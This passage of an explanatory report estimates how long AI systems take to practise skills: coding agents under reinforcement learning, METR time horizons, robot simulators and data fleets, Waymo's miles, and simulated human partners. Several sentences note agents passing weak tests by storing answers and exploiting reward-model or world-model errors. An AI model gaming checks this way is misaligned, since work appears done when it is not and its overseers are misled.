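- The agent writes 500,000 tokens per attempt at 100 tokens per second, which takes 83 minutes. The token count is the average that Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* uses in its cost calculation.
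- It makes 1,000 short tool calls, such as opening a file or searching the code, at one second each, which takes 17 minutes.
- It builds the program and runs the full set of tests 40 times, at three minutes each, which takes 120 minutes.
- The final scoring takes 10 minutes, and updating the policy takes another 10.
- In each round, the model makes 64 attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 4,096 agents work at once.
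- Training takes 150 rounds, roughly the number of updates that the mathematics specialist of Ma and colleagues needed, or 1,000 on a more cautious view.

An attempt takes 220 minutes, so the speed-up is only about 4.4, although the agent writes far faster than a person types. With scoring and the update, a round takes four hours. Training therefore takes 25 days for 150 rounds and 167 days for 1,000.

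The agents go through about 1,100 years of task time in the 25 days, or 35 lifetimes. More agents would not shorten the training, because each already makes only one attempt per round. With only 512 agents, each would have to make eight attempts per round, one after another, and 150 rounds would take 185 days.

Running the tests takes up half of every round, more than any other item. The table shows how the total changes if developers make the model or the tests ten times faster.

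| Minutes per round | As assumed | Model 10 times faster | Tests 10 times faster | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tokens | 83 | 8 | 83 | 8 |
| Short tool calls | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Builds and tests | 120 | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Scoring and update | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 240 | 165 | 132 | 57 |
| Days for 150 rounds | 25 | 17 | 14 | 6 |
| Days for 1,000 rounds | 167 | 115 | 92 | 40 |

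Even an infinitely fast model would need 137 minutes per attempt unless the tests also became faster, so the speed-up could be at most a factor of 7. Anyone who assumes that a model running 100 times faster learns 100 times faster will be far too optimistic about this sort of work.

The compute is affordable. Mechanize assumes a price of $15 per million tokens, so an attempt costs $7.50 and all 614,400 attempts in 150 rounds cost about $4.6 million. But Mechanize's full estimate is 10,000 years of tasks, which means 640,000 years of attempts. Completing those in 100 days, at a speed-up of 4.4, would take more than half a million agents working at once.

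Developers could overlap rounds, as OpenAI did. But a coding agent that is scored only at the end has to finish an attempt before it can learn from it. Intermediate scores, such as one for each working part of the program, would shorten the wait, though they can also teach an agent to collect easy points and neglect the program as a whole.

### What still runs on an outside clock

Some waits inside a digital task are artificial. If a program does something every night, developers can give the virtual computer a false clock so that the program does it immediately. Compilers and tests are harder to speed up because they do real computation. Splitting them across more processors helps until the steps that depend on one another take up most of the time.

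Live services cause longer waits. Suppose each of the 4,096 agents makes 100 requests to a real website that accepts 60 requests a minute in total. The round then takes nearly five days however fast the model is, and 150 rounds take almost two years. A real website also changes between attempts, and nobody can undo an email an agent has sent. Developers therefore replace live services with copies they control, which can leave out the faults and surprises of the originals. This problem is harder with simulated shops and feedback from real users, because the other party is a person.

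Research on AI itself is the most important case for forecasts of fast progress. To find out whether a change improves a training run, an agent has to do some training. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small system called autoresearch, in which a coding agent edits a language model's training program, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the change only if the result improves. According to traeai, he also did a longer run of 700 experiments that kept 20 improvements. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

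At five minutes each, 700 experiments take 58 hours one after another. An agent that thought a hundred times faster would still need those hours. With more chips, it could test several changes at once, but parallel experiments could not build on each other's improvements. Karpathy's task was also convenient because a five-minute run was a good enough guide to a two-hour one. Many questions about large models cannot be tested with such short runs.

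### When the environment costs more than the agent

Cotra's formula for training compute counts the model's FLOP but has no term for the environment. The omission hardly matters for a model that reads text or writes proofs, but it matters more when the environment is a large program. In 2018, OpenAI trained its Dota 2 system on 256 GPUs and 128,000 ordinary processor cores, or 500 cores per GPU. Berner and colleagues gave the system the positions and health of the units as numbers instead of images, because rendering every frame would have required many times more computation. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots require that kind of extra computation.

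For the 16-hour task, suppose each attempt occupies eight processor cores at four cents per core-hour. The environment then costs about $1.20 per attempt, against $7.50 for the agent. Suppose instead that the task is AI research, and the 40 test runs are five-minute training experiments on one GPU at $2 an hour. The experiments then cost about $6.70, nearly as much as the agent. If each experiment needs eight GPUs, they cost $53, or seven times as much as the agent. The 4,096 agents would then need nearly 33,000 GPUs while their experiments are running.

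Practice in AI research is harder to run in parallel than practice in ordinary programming because the data centre has to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. A forecaster who divides the data centre's total FLOP by the FLOP needed to run one copy of the model will therefore overestimate N, the number of copies that can practise at once. If each experiment is the size of a frontier training run, N could be one.

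### The shortage of good scoring

Reinforcement learning for language models has worked best where a program can verify the result, as in coding and mathematics, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. Verification is hard even in programming. Barnett and colleagues, whose approach depends on automatic tests, say that writing effective and comprehensive tests takes a great deal of engineering. If a test checks a program on 20 inputs, an agent can pass by storing the 20 correct answers. An agent that makes thousands of attempts at the same task is likely to find such a shortcut, and training then reinforces it.

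Mechanize argues that developers should pay for better tasks because they already spend so much on running them. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. A badly scored task wastes all of that money. The argument is reasonable, but Mechanize has a financial interest in it.

Much office work has no automatic test. GDPval, a collection of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, includes filing a tax return for a fictitious person and preparing slides for a resort. Human experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that GPT-5.2, then the best model, won or tied about 71% of these comparisons. This method is good for testing a finished model but slow for training one. If grading each of the 4,096 attempts in a round took half an hour,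 it would take 256 experts a full working day. A round would last about 28 hours instead of four, and 150 rounds would take 174 days instead of 25.

Developers can reduce the delay by training a reward model to predict the experts' verdicts. Cotra pointed out that this works well if judging the work is much easier to learn than doing it, because a few human grades can then supply rewards for a very large number of attempts. The risk is that the agent learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Experts therefore have to grade new work regularly, and the estimate again has to include their working days.

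### How long a task models can now finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress in time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. In the table published with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a month later.

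In the January table, horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% but did not change the direction of the trend.

The measurements are now close to the longest horizon the tasks can measure. Most tasks in the original collection took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Version 1.1 added longer ones, but METR still calls values above 16 hours unreliable in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model that solves almost everything in the collection could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. To find out, METR would need many more long tasks and people to do them, and timing a person on a month-long task takes a month.

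*Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports AI systems completing week-long programming tasks, but these individual successes don't establish a week-long horizon, which depends on how often a model succeeds across many tasks. METR's tasks also have clear goals and checkable results, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do two days of an employee's ordinary work.

The lengthening horizons are consistent with practice on computers running much faster than real time, but they don't prove it, because models also improved as developers trained larger networks, let them reason for longer before answering, and gave them better tools. According to *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, reinforcement learning and reasoning models probably sped up progress in 2025 only somewhat compared with the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says the data on how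 reinforcement learning scales is thin. For tasks a model can already solve with more reasoning, using compute for that reasoning is often more efficient than using it for further reinforcement learning.

Part of the recent pace may also be temporary. According to *METR Time Horizons*, growth was about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from threefold before 2024, and would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. A developer that spends a thousandth of its budget on practice can increase that spending a thousandfold only once, and after that practice can grow only as fast as the budget.

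The biggest open question for calendar time is whether a model has to practise on tasks as long as the ones it will do. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether an agent that does month-long work needs a training environment that lasts a month. At the speeds assumed for the 16-hour task, an attempt at a month's work, about 160 hours, would take a day and a half, so 150 rounds would take 231 days and 1,000 rounds more than four years. If skills learned on 16-hour tasks carry over to month-long ones, developers avoid nearly all of that time. They could test this by training two copies of a model with equal compute, one on short tasks and the other on long ones, and comparing them on tasks longer than either has practised.

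## Physical tasks: simulators and fleets of robots

A coding agent can practise several times faster than a person works, and developers reset its task by deleting a virtual computer. But a robot that folds towels gains only an hour of experience per hour of folding, and someone has to crumple the towel again before the next attempt. On real hardware, the speed-up s in the calendar-time formula is 1, and every extra copy is a machine that costs money and breaks down.

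Robot builders can shorten the calendar time that learning takes in four ways. They can simulate the robot and its surroundings, which turns the practice into a digital task. They can run many real robots side by side. They can learn from recordings of people, who already handle objects all day. Or they can pretrain a policy on existing data and leave only a short period of practice for the real machine. Most projects now mix these methods, so a calendar estimate depends on how much real-world time is still needed after the faster methods have done as much as they can.

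### Thousands of robots on one chip

A robot simulator is built around a physics engine, a program that calculates in tiny time steps how bodies move, collide and slide. Older training systems ran the physics on ordinary processors and the neural network on a GPU, and copying data between the two could take 50 times as long as the GPU's own work. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) ran the physics, the rewards and the network updates on the same GPU, so one chip could simulate thousands of robots without this copying.

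"Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes training ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. In each round, 4,096 simulated robots made 24 control decisions each, covering about half a second of walking, and the training program then updated their shared policy. After 1,500 rounds, which took less than 20 minutes, the policy could climb steps 20 centimetres high almost every time. Similar projects had taken between 12 and 120 hours.

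Together the robots walked for about 34 days, but each walked for only 12 minutes. A single simulated robot therefore gathered experience at little more than half the rate of a real one. The simulator as a whole gathered it nearly 2,500 times faster than one real robot could, entirely by running many copies at once, as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had.

Rudin and colleagues arranged the terrain in levels, like a video game. Steps were 5 centimetres high at the first level and 20 at the top. A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved up a level, and one that covered less than half the required distance moved down. After 500 rounds, the policy could cross slopes and go down stairs, but learning to climb them took longer. Some stages depended on earlier ones, but this caused little delay because each round took less than a second.

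Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, and more slowly after that. With the amount of data per update held constant, adding robots shortened the stretch of walking from each. When the stretches were shorter than about half a second, the training algorithm could no longer link movements to their results, and learning suffered.

The method has since spread to two-legged robots. According to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*, Figure AI taught its humanoid to walk by reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated robots. Simulation has thus reduced the calendar time for learning to walk to minutes or days.

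### Varying the simulated world

A policy that practises in a single simulated world also learns that world's errors. If the simulated floor is slightly too sticky, the robot will slip on a real one. The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which developers train the policy in many versions of the simulation, with different friction, weights, lighting and sensor errors, in the hope that the real world falls within the range. Rudin and colleagues varied ground friction by a factor of 2.5, added noise to the sensor readings, and shoved each simulated robot every ten seconds.

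OpenAI took the idea much further with a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out the moves, and the policy carried them out with five fingers. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, or some 400 human lifetimes. It ran for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each.

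Training began with one simulated hand and cube, whose settings were based on measurements of the real equipment. From time to time the system set one property, such as the weight of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, the cube's weight ranged from 36 to 158 grams, its width from 49 to 66 millimetres, and gravity from about 60% to 140% of the earth's.

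No single way of moving the fingers suits all those cubes, so much of what the policy learned was how to identify quickly the sort of cube it was holding and adapt to it. In simulated tests, its first turn of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues erased its memory partway through a trial, the policy slowed down and then recovered.

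They then tested several policies on the real hand, with ten trials each. Solving a fully scrambled cube took 43 successful moves in a row.

| Policy | Average successful moves | Completed half the moves | Completed all the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks of training | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks of training | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months of training at larger scale | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
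| The same policy, without sensors in the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best result, 20%, was two successes in ten trials, using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. After four hundred lifetimes of practice, the policy still usually dropped the cube or got stuck before it finished.

### What the simulator leaves out

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance between simulator and reality. Akkaya and colleagues measured it on an easier task, in which the robot hand had to turn a block to one position after another, up to 50 times. The policy with manually set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. Their best policy averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand.

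In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg gives three reasons for the gap. When a gripper handles an object, the points of contact keep changing, the materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic details of the surfaces. Engineers can barely measure these things, let alone model them, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. In a UC Berkeley News interview that appeared in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he adds that simulation works fairly well for running and acrobatics. A walking robot deals mostly with firm ground and can correct a bad step with the next one.

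Hardware also changes with use. Akkaya and colleagues reran an older block-turning policy after modifying the hand and its surroundings, and its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. The hand's artificial tendons wore out so often that the team enlarged a pulley in the wrist, which made one tendon last more than three times as long. A factory policy would have to cope with such changes for years.

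Randomization can make up for some of the simulator's errors, but Akkaya and colleagues found that the wider the fixed ranges were, the longer a policy took to learn from scratch. Poor knowledge of the physics calls for wider ranges and so raises E, the total experience. The extra experience is worthwhile while simulation takes little compute, but randomization fails if the simulator leaves out an effect altogether, because no range of settings will then include the real world.

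### Simulators that learn from video

Developers are now trying to replace hand-written physics with world models, which are neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras will see next if it makes a certain movement. A world model is trained on video, so it can learn how cloth folds or liquid pours without anyone writing equations for them.

*DreamDojo* (2026) describes a world model trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people. The model can keep a simulated scene stable for over a minute, which limits it to short tasks. It runs in real time, at ten frames a second, so a developer has to run many copies to get a speed-up.

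World models can already improve policies. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy trained by imitation succeeded on 43.4% of attempts across four tasks with a real robot. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised this to 75.1%. Success at moving a cup rose from 33% to 83%, but success at Push-T, a standard test in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, reached only 49%. Pushing depends heavily on friction, which may be why Push-T had the lowest final success rate, though four tasks are too few to be sure.

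A world model that learns from video has no direct measurements of force, and a policy trained against it can exploit its mistakes, just as a coding agent can exploit a bad test. Researchers therefore need to compare simulated and real results directly. *RoboDojo* (2026) makes that possible with a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. Even the simulated tasks are hard. According to ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the electronics company Xiaomi's new robot model scored 13.9 on the benchmark and the runner-up scored 8.8, although Xiaomi's model scored 74.5 on another set of simulated tasks.

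### How many robots make a lifetime

If simulation can't teach a robot to handle objects, the robot has to collect experience in the real world. Around 2016, Google ran what Construction Physics calls an "arm farm", a group of robot arms that tried to pick up objects all day while a program recorded whether each attempt succeeded. Few developers seem to work this way now. Teleoperation is more common. A person steers the robot through a task while the system records the camera images and every joint movement. The recordings match the robot exactly, but each robot needs an operator, who usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

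One lifetime of experience is about 278,000 hours. Collecting that much in a year would take about 32 robots running nonstop, and collecting a thousand lifetimes in a year would take about 32,000.

Real robots stop often. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a training centre in Wuhan where 70 people work eight-hour shifts to train 46 humanoids. The centre produces about 100 hours of usable data a day, or a little over two hours per robot. Less than a fifth of the trainers' working time becomes usable data, because there are more trainers than robots and the trainers also have to reset scenes and repeat failed attempts.

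| How much the robots work | Hours per robot per year | Robots for 1 lifetime in a year | For 30 lifetimes | For 1,000 lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without stopping | 8,766 | 32 | 950 | 32,000 |
| 16 hours a day, 300 days a year | 4,800 | 58 | 1,700 | 58,000 |
| At the Wuhan rate, every day | 790 | 350 | 10,500 | 350,000 |

The middle row is a guess at what a fleet could do if it worked by itself and needed only resets and repairs. At the Wuhan rate, one lifetime a year would also take about 530 trainers, which a company could manage. A thousand lifetimes a year would take about 530,000 trainers, which would be a new industry.

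Existing fleets are far from these numbers. A centre in Beijing with more than 150 robots has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data, about a tenth of a lifetime, according to Global Times' *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026). Goldberg reports that machines made by Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million parcels. Robots that earn money as they learn can stay in service for longer, but their data is very repetitive, as Construction Physics points out, so they learn much less from the hundred-millionth parcel than from one of the first thousand.

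### Recording people instead

People can collect data by wearing cameras and sensors while they work, so nobody has to build a robot first. This explains most of the growth in robot data since 2025.

| Data behind a model or collection | Hours | Lifetimes | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | over 10,000 | 0.04 | Robots |
| GR00T 1.7 (NVIDIA) | about 40,000 | 0.14 | Robots, human video and simulation |
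| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000, plus 7,200 on real robots | 0.4 | Recordings made without a robot |
| Riemann-1.0 (a Chinese start-up) | 232,000 | 0.8 | Mixed |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | over 500,000 | 1.8 | Devices worn by people |
| Human-1M (NVIDIA) | 1 million, of which 100,000 public | 3.6 | Video and hand tracking of people |

The figures for π0, GR00T and Riemann-1.0 come from the Chinese technology site 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), which also reports that the start-up aims for a million hours by the end of 2026. O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026) describes the last collection. Some large collections are measured in attempts instead of hours. For example, OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) announced over a million recorded robot movements across 217 tasks.

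An hour in the bottom row teaches a robot less than an hour in the top row. O'Shei notes that video of human hands shows what a person is trying to do but not the forces in the joints, the sense of touch, or the limits of a particular robot's wrist or gripper. The developers are betting that a robot can learn the general shape of a task from people and the rest from a little practice on its own body.

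### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train the large language models of 2025 that can also process pictures. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data, and a large group of people and robots had taken almost a year to collect it. If a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and collection continues at that rate, the robot will be ready in about 100,000 years.

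Goldberg doesn't expect to wait that long. He accepts Sutton's argument that general learning methods fed with enough data eventually beat hand-built ones, and questions only when that will happen in robotics. In his Robot Report interview, he said that robots would not replace surgeons or butlers in the next two, five or even ten years.

The assumption of a constant rate has held up worst. Generalist's half a million hours come to 57 years, and NVIDIA's million to 114. TrendFlows' *The 99% Line* reports that Generalist had about 270,000 hours in November 2025 and over 500,000 five months later. If its collection kept doubling at that pace, it would pass 100,000 years of data in about five years. That would be 877 million hours, or a year's full-time work for some 440,000 people, and would cost about $18 billion at an assumed $20 an hour. That is a vast sum for recording housework and factory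 work, but the obstacle would be money rather than thousands of years of collection. This estimate also counts recordings of people as robot data, which Goldberg would dispute. He considers video unreliable because software cannot recover precise finger movements from flat images, although sensors worn on the hands partly avoid this problem.

The assumption about how much data a robot needs is harder to test. Nobody has shown that an hour of movement is as useful for training as an hour of reading. The brokerage GF Securities estimates that useful robots will require at least 10 million hours of data, which is 36 lifetimes and almost 90 times less than Goldberg's figure. Global Times reports the estimate without explaining how the brokerage reached it. Goldberg thinks robots may need more data than language models do, because physical work is more complicated than text.

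Roboticists are split over how far data will get them. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the arguments from a debate on that claim, which Goldberg hosted at the field's largest conference in May 2025. Goldberg recommends combining learned policies with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and then collect data as they work. He has a commercial interest in this view, since Ambi works that way.

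Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims that robot models improve predictably with more data and compute, as language models do. Xiaomi reports the same pattern, with no sign of levelling off. Both companies train such models, so they have an interest in these claims. If the claims are right, the amount of data needed depends on how good the robot has to be, so there is no single data gap to close.

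### A few hours on the real machine

Byrnes left open whether the final practice on real objects would take an afternoon or several years. For simple tasks in 2026, it takes closer to an afternoon.

Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a model whose initial training included no robot data. The model then trained on about one hour of robot data for each task, from which it had to learn both the task and how to control the robot's body. It succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% for a model without the initial training. These averages cover only three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it admits that other tasks did not reach 99%.

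A 99% success rate is not always enough. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so a robot working continuously at that speed would fail about once every 20 minutes.

Xiaomi's results are less impressive. With under ten hours of demonstrations per task, its model succeeded on 75% of attempts across four tasks, compared with 40% for the older model π0.5 with the same data. With up to 40 hours, Xiaomi's model reached 85%. On one task, refilling a printer, its success rate fell from 70% to 60% with more data, which suggests that the number of trials was small.

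In these cases people supplied most of the task-specific data. A robot that learns from its own attempts can go beyond what people showed it, but someone has to judge each attempt and put everything back. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) removes most of that work. After each attempt, a vision-language model lists the tasks that are now possible in the scene and picks one on which the robot has recently done badly. If the robot has just put a cup in a drawer, it can practise taking the cup out. The same model compares pictures from before and after each attempt to judge whether it succeeded. Only a small added network is trained, while the pretrained policy stays fixed.

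Success across eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In a typical run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, or one every 47 seconds, and people had to step in 30 times to sort out the scene, or once every 12 minutes. If each intervention takes two minutes, one person can look after at most six robots, so a fleet of 32,000 would need more than 5,000 people on duty around the clock.

All these tasks are short. Suppose a robot has to learn to wire a small flat, which takes it eight hours, and that it needs 150 rounds of practice with a day in between to strip out the wiring. Training would take 300 days, however many robots and flats the developers used. They could avoid most of this time if the job breaks down into steps, such as fitting a socket, that the robot can practise hundreds of times a day. It is unclear whether wiring a flat is much more than a series of such steps. Cotra raised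 the same question about long-horizon skills in general, and no robot experiment has yet tested it on a task this long.

### Self-driving cars

Robots have had more real-world practice at driving than at any other skill. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, and in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. By 2019, according to Construction Physics, Waymo had driven 10 million miles on real roads and 10 billion in simulation. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* gives later figures of over 20 million real miles and 20 billion simulated ones, which is still a thousand simulated miles for each real one.

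At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 20 billion miles is about 114,000 years of driving, slightly more than Goldberg's data gap. Waymo collected about as much simulated experience for one skill as a chatbot gets in training, and driving involves far fewer kinds of physical contact than using a hand does. A simulated mile is probably worth more than an ordinary real one, because engineers can choose the difficult moments and replay them with variations. But a simulator contains only the situations that people have put into it or the cars have already met, so Waymo still needed the real miles.

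Fleets of robots have grown quickly. Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles without anyone at the wheel by June 2025 (EVMagz) and 170.7 million by December (Chowdhry, 2026, in *Waymo*). In September 2026, Waymo (2026) reported a total of 270 million autonomous miles. At 20 miles an hour, that is about 49 lifetimes of driving, for a skill that most people pick up in a few dozen hours of lessons. The comparison slightly overstates how quickly people learn, since a learner driver has already spent about 17 years finding out how objects and other people behave.

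Some of these miles served to show that the cars were safe. Human drivers in America cause a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does better, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo has roughly 3,000 cars, according to Electrek (2026). If each drives 200 miles a day, the fleet needs 500 days to cover that distance, and strictly speaking a major change to the software restarts the count. In practice the company also tracks more frequent events, such as crashes that set off an airbag, so it can assess safety much sooner. All this testing counts towards u in the calendar-time formula.

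The skill has carried over well to new places. Of the 96 million miles, 46 million were in Phoenix, 30 million in San Francisco, 16 million in Los Angeles and 3 million in Austin. By February 2026 the company was operating in ten American cities. It can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), though it takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. In Nashville, the cars began driving without a person at the wheel in February 2026, and by September riders, including teenagers, could hail one across 50 square miles of the city.

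Waymo took 11 years in Phoenix but months in Nashville, so multiplying the Phoenix figure by the number of cities would overestimate the total time. Identical cars can share everything they learn through a software update, but what Waymo learned is private, so a rival company has to collect its own miles. When InsideEVs published *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, Tesla's robotaxis ran only in Austin, and just a few of them had no human on board to take over.

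## Tasks that involve people and organisations

Selling, managing, teaching and negotiating depend almost entirely on how other people respond, and often on winning their trust, which driving rarely requires. Practice with real people runs at the speed of conversation, so s in the calendar-time formula is 1, and a customer who has lost patience cannot be returned to their earlier state for another attempt. Developers have therefore looked for substitutes for real people, either copies of the learner or models that imitate people. Practice with either can run as fast as the hardware allows. A calendar estimate depends on how much practice with real people is still needed afterwards.

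### Practising with copies of oneself

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five trained by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. This works well in a contest because an opponent's mistake can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to show why cooperation is different. In the competitive game, the program prepares for its opponent's best move and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses the path on which both players can earn 8 points, but they get 1 if the person makes a mistake.

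Copies that train together can also develop private conventions. Programs that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi this way used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

Carroll and colleagues tested the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens. In some the cooks easily collide, and in others they have to work out a joint strategy, such as passing onions over a counter. For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They trained one model to imitate the players in half of the data and a second on the other half, to serve as a test partner. One agent learned by self-play, another by playing with a changing population of agents, and a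 third by playing with the first imitation model.

The agents that had trained only with other agents did very well together but far worse with the imitated person. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, and each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent that had trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for instance, the self-play agents moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

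The human data that made the difference was only about 18,000 time steps per kitchen. A newer Overcooked simulator produces that many in less than a second, running at 30,000 steps a second on one chip. If a learner needs human data only to find out which conventions people use, the part of E that has to come from people may be very small.

Later work suggests that, in this game, an agent may not need to learn from human play at all. Carroll and colleagues had suspected that an agent trained in many different kitchens would have to learn more general ways of cooperating. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) first trained a population of self-play agents in randomly generated kitchens. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them and to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating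 the partner. In a test with 73 people in two of the original kitchens, this agent scored higher than five rivals. It had never practised in either kitchen and had not trained on human play. Players also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

One of the methods it beat had done well with people. That method, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains an agent with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. When the agent played with a person in the ring-shaped kitchen, the two outscored pairs that included an expert human.

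Varied partners therefore help a lot when everyone wants the same thing, but less when people have preferences the score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Agents that practise together for points learn to make only onion soup, and one of them spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. Developers can add tomato-lovers to the population once they know such people exist, but in a sales office or a hospital ward they would not know all the preferences in advance.

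In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so it is hard to win without allies. In 2021 researchers at Meta trained an agent from scratch by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game without messages its strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games. The team's next agents also searched for strong moves, but were penalised for straying too far from how people play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, again without messages, two of these agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

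Meta's Cicero (2022) added negotiation, playing Diplomacy with a language model trained on messages from some 40,000 human games. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than double the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Like AlphaStar, it learned conventions from recorded human play and gained much of its skill through fast practice. This was possible because thousands of people had already played Diplomacy online and their messages had been saved, but few workplaces have such complete records.

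### Simulated customers

Language models can now play the other person. A simulated customer answers in seconds and starts over with each attempt, which turns customer service into a digital task. Researchers have only recently begun to check how closely simulated customers resemble real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still describes direct comparisons in interactive settings as scarce.

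*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real people with 31 language-model simulators on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customers' requests under a company's rules. The simulated customers made the job easier, which inflated the agents' success rates. Their feedback was uniformly positive, whereas real people expressed dissatisfaction in a calibrated way. The automatic score, which checks the result against fixed rules, was unrelated to people's opinions of the service quality. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real people on the same task.

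These comparisons are about testing agents, but the same flaws would probably do more damage in training. Praise that never varies gives an agent nothing to learn from. An agent whose simulated customers always explain themselves clearly doesn't practise helping someone who is vague or annoyed. Over many rounds, training would also reinforce whatever happened to score well with the simulator, just as a coding agent learns to exploit a weak test.

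Carroll and colleagues suggested two remedies that apply here. The first is to train the agent with many imperfect models of people that together cover the range of human behaviour, as robot developers do when they vary friction and weight in simulation. This fails in the same way if none of the models behaves like the customers the agent will meet. The second is to record real people interacting with the current version of the agent, use the recordings to correct the model of people, and repeat.

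The second remedy adds time with real people to the schedule. Suppose a round with simulated customers takes an hour and training takes 150 rounds, which is just over six days. If the developers also spend one day with several hundred real customers after every ten rounds, those 15 days bring the total to three weeks. Making the simulator ten times faster would save less than six days. Three weeks is still much less than training entirely with real customers would take, provided the simulator is accurate enough for ten rounds at a time to be useful.

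### The same business, simulated and real

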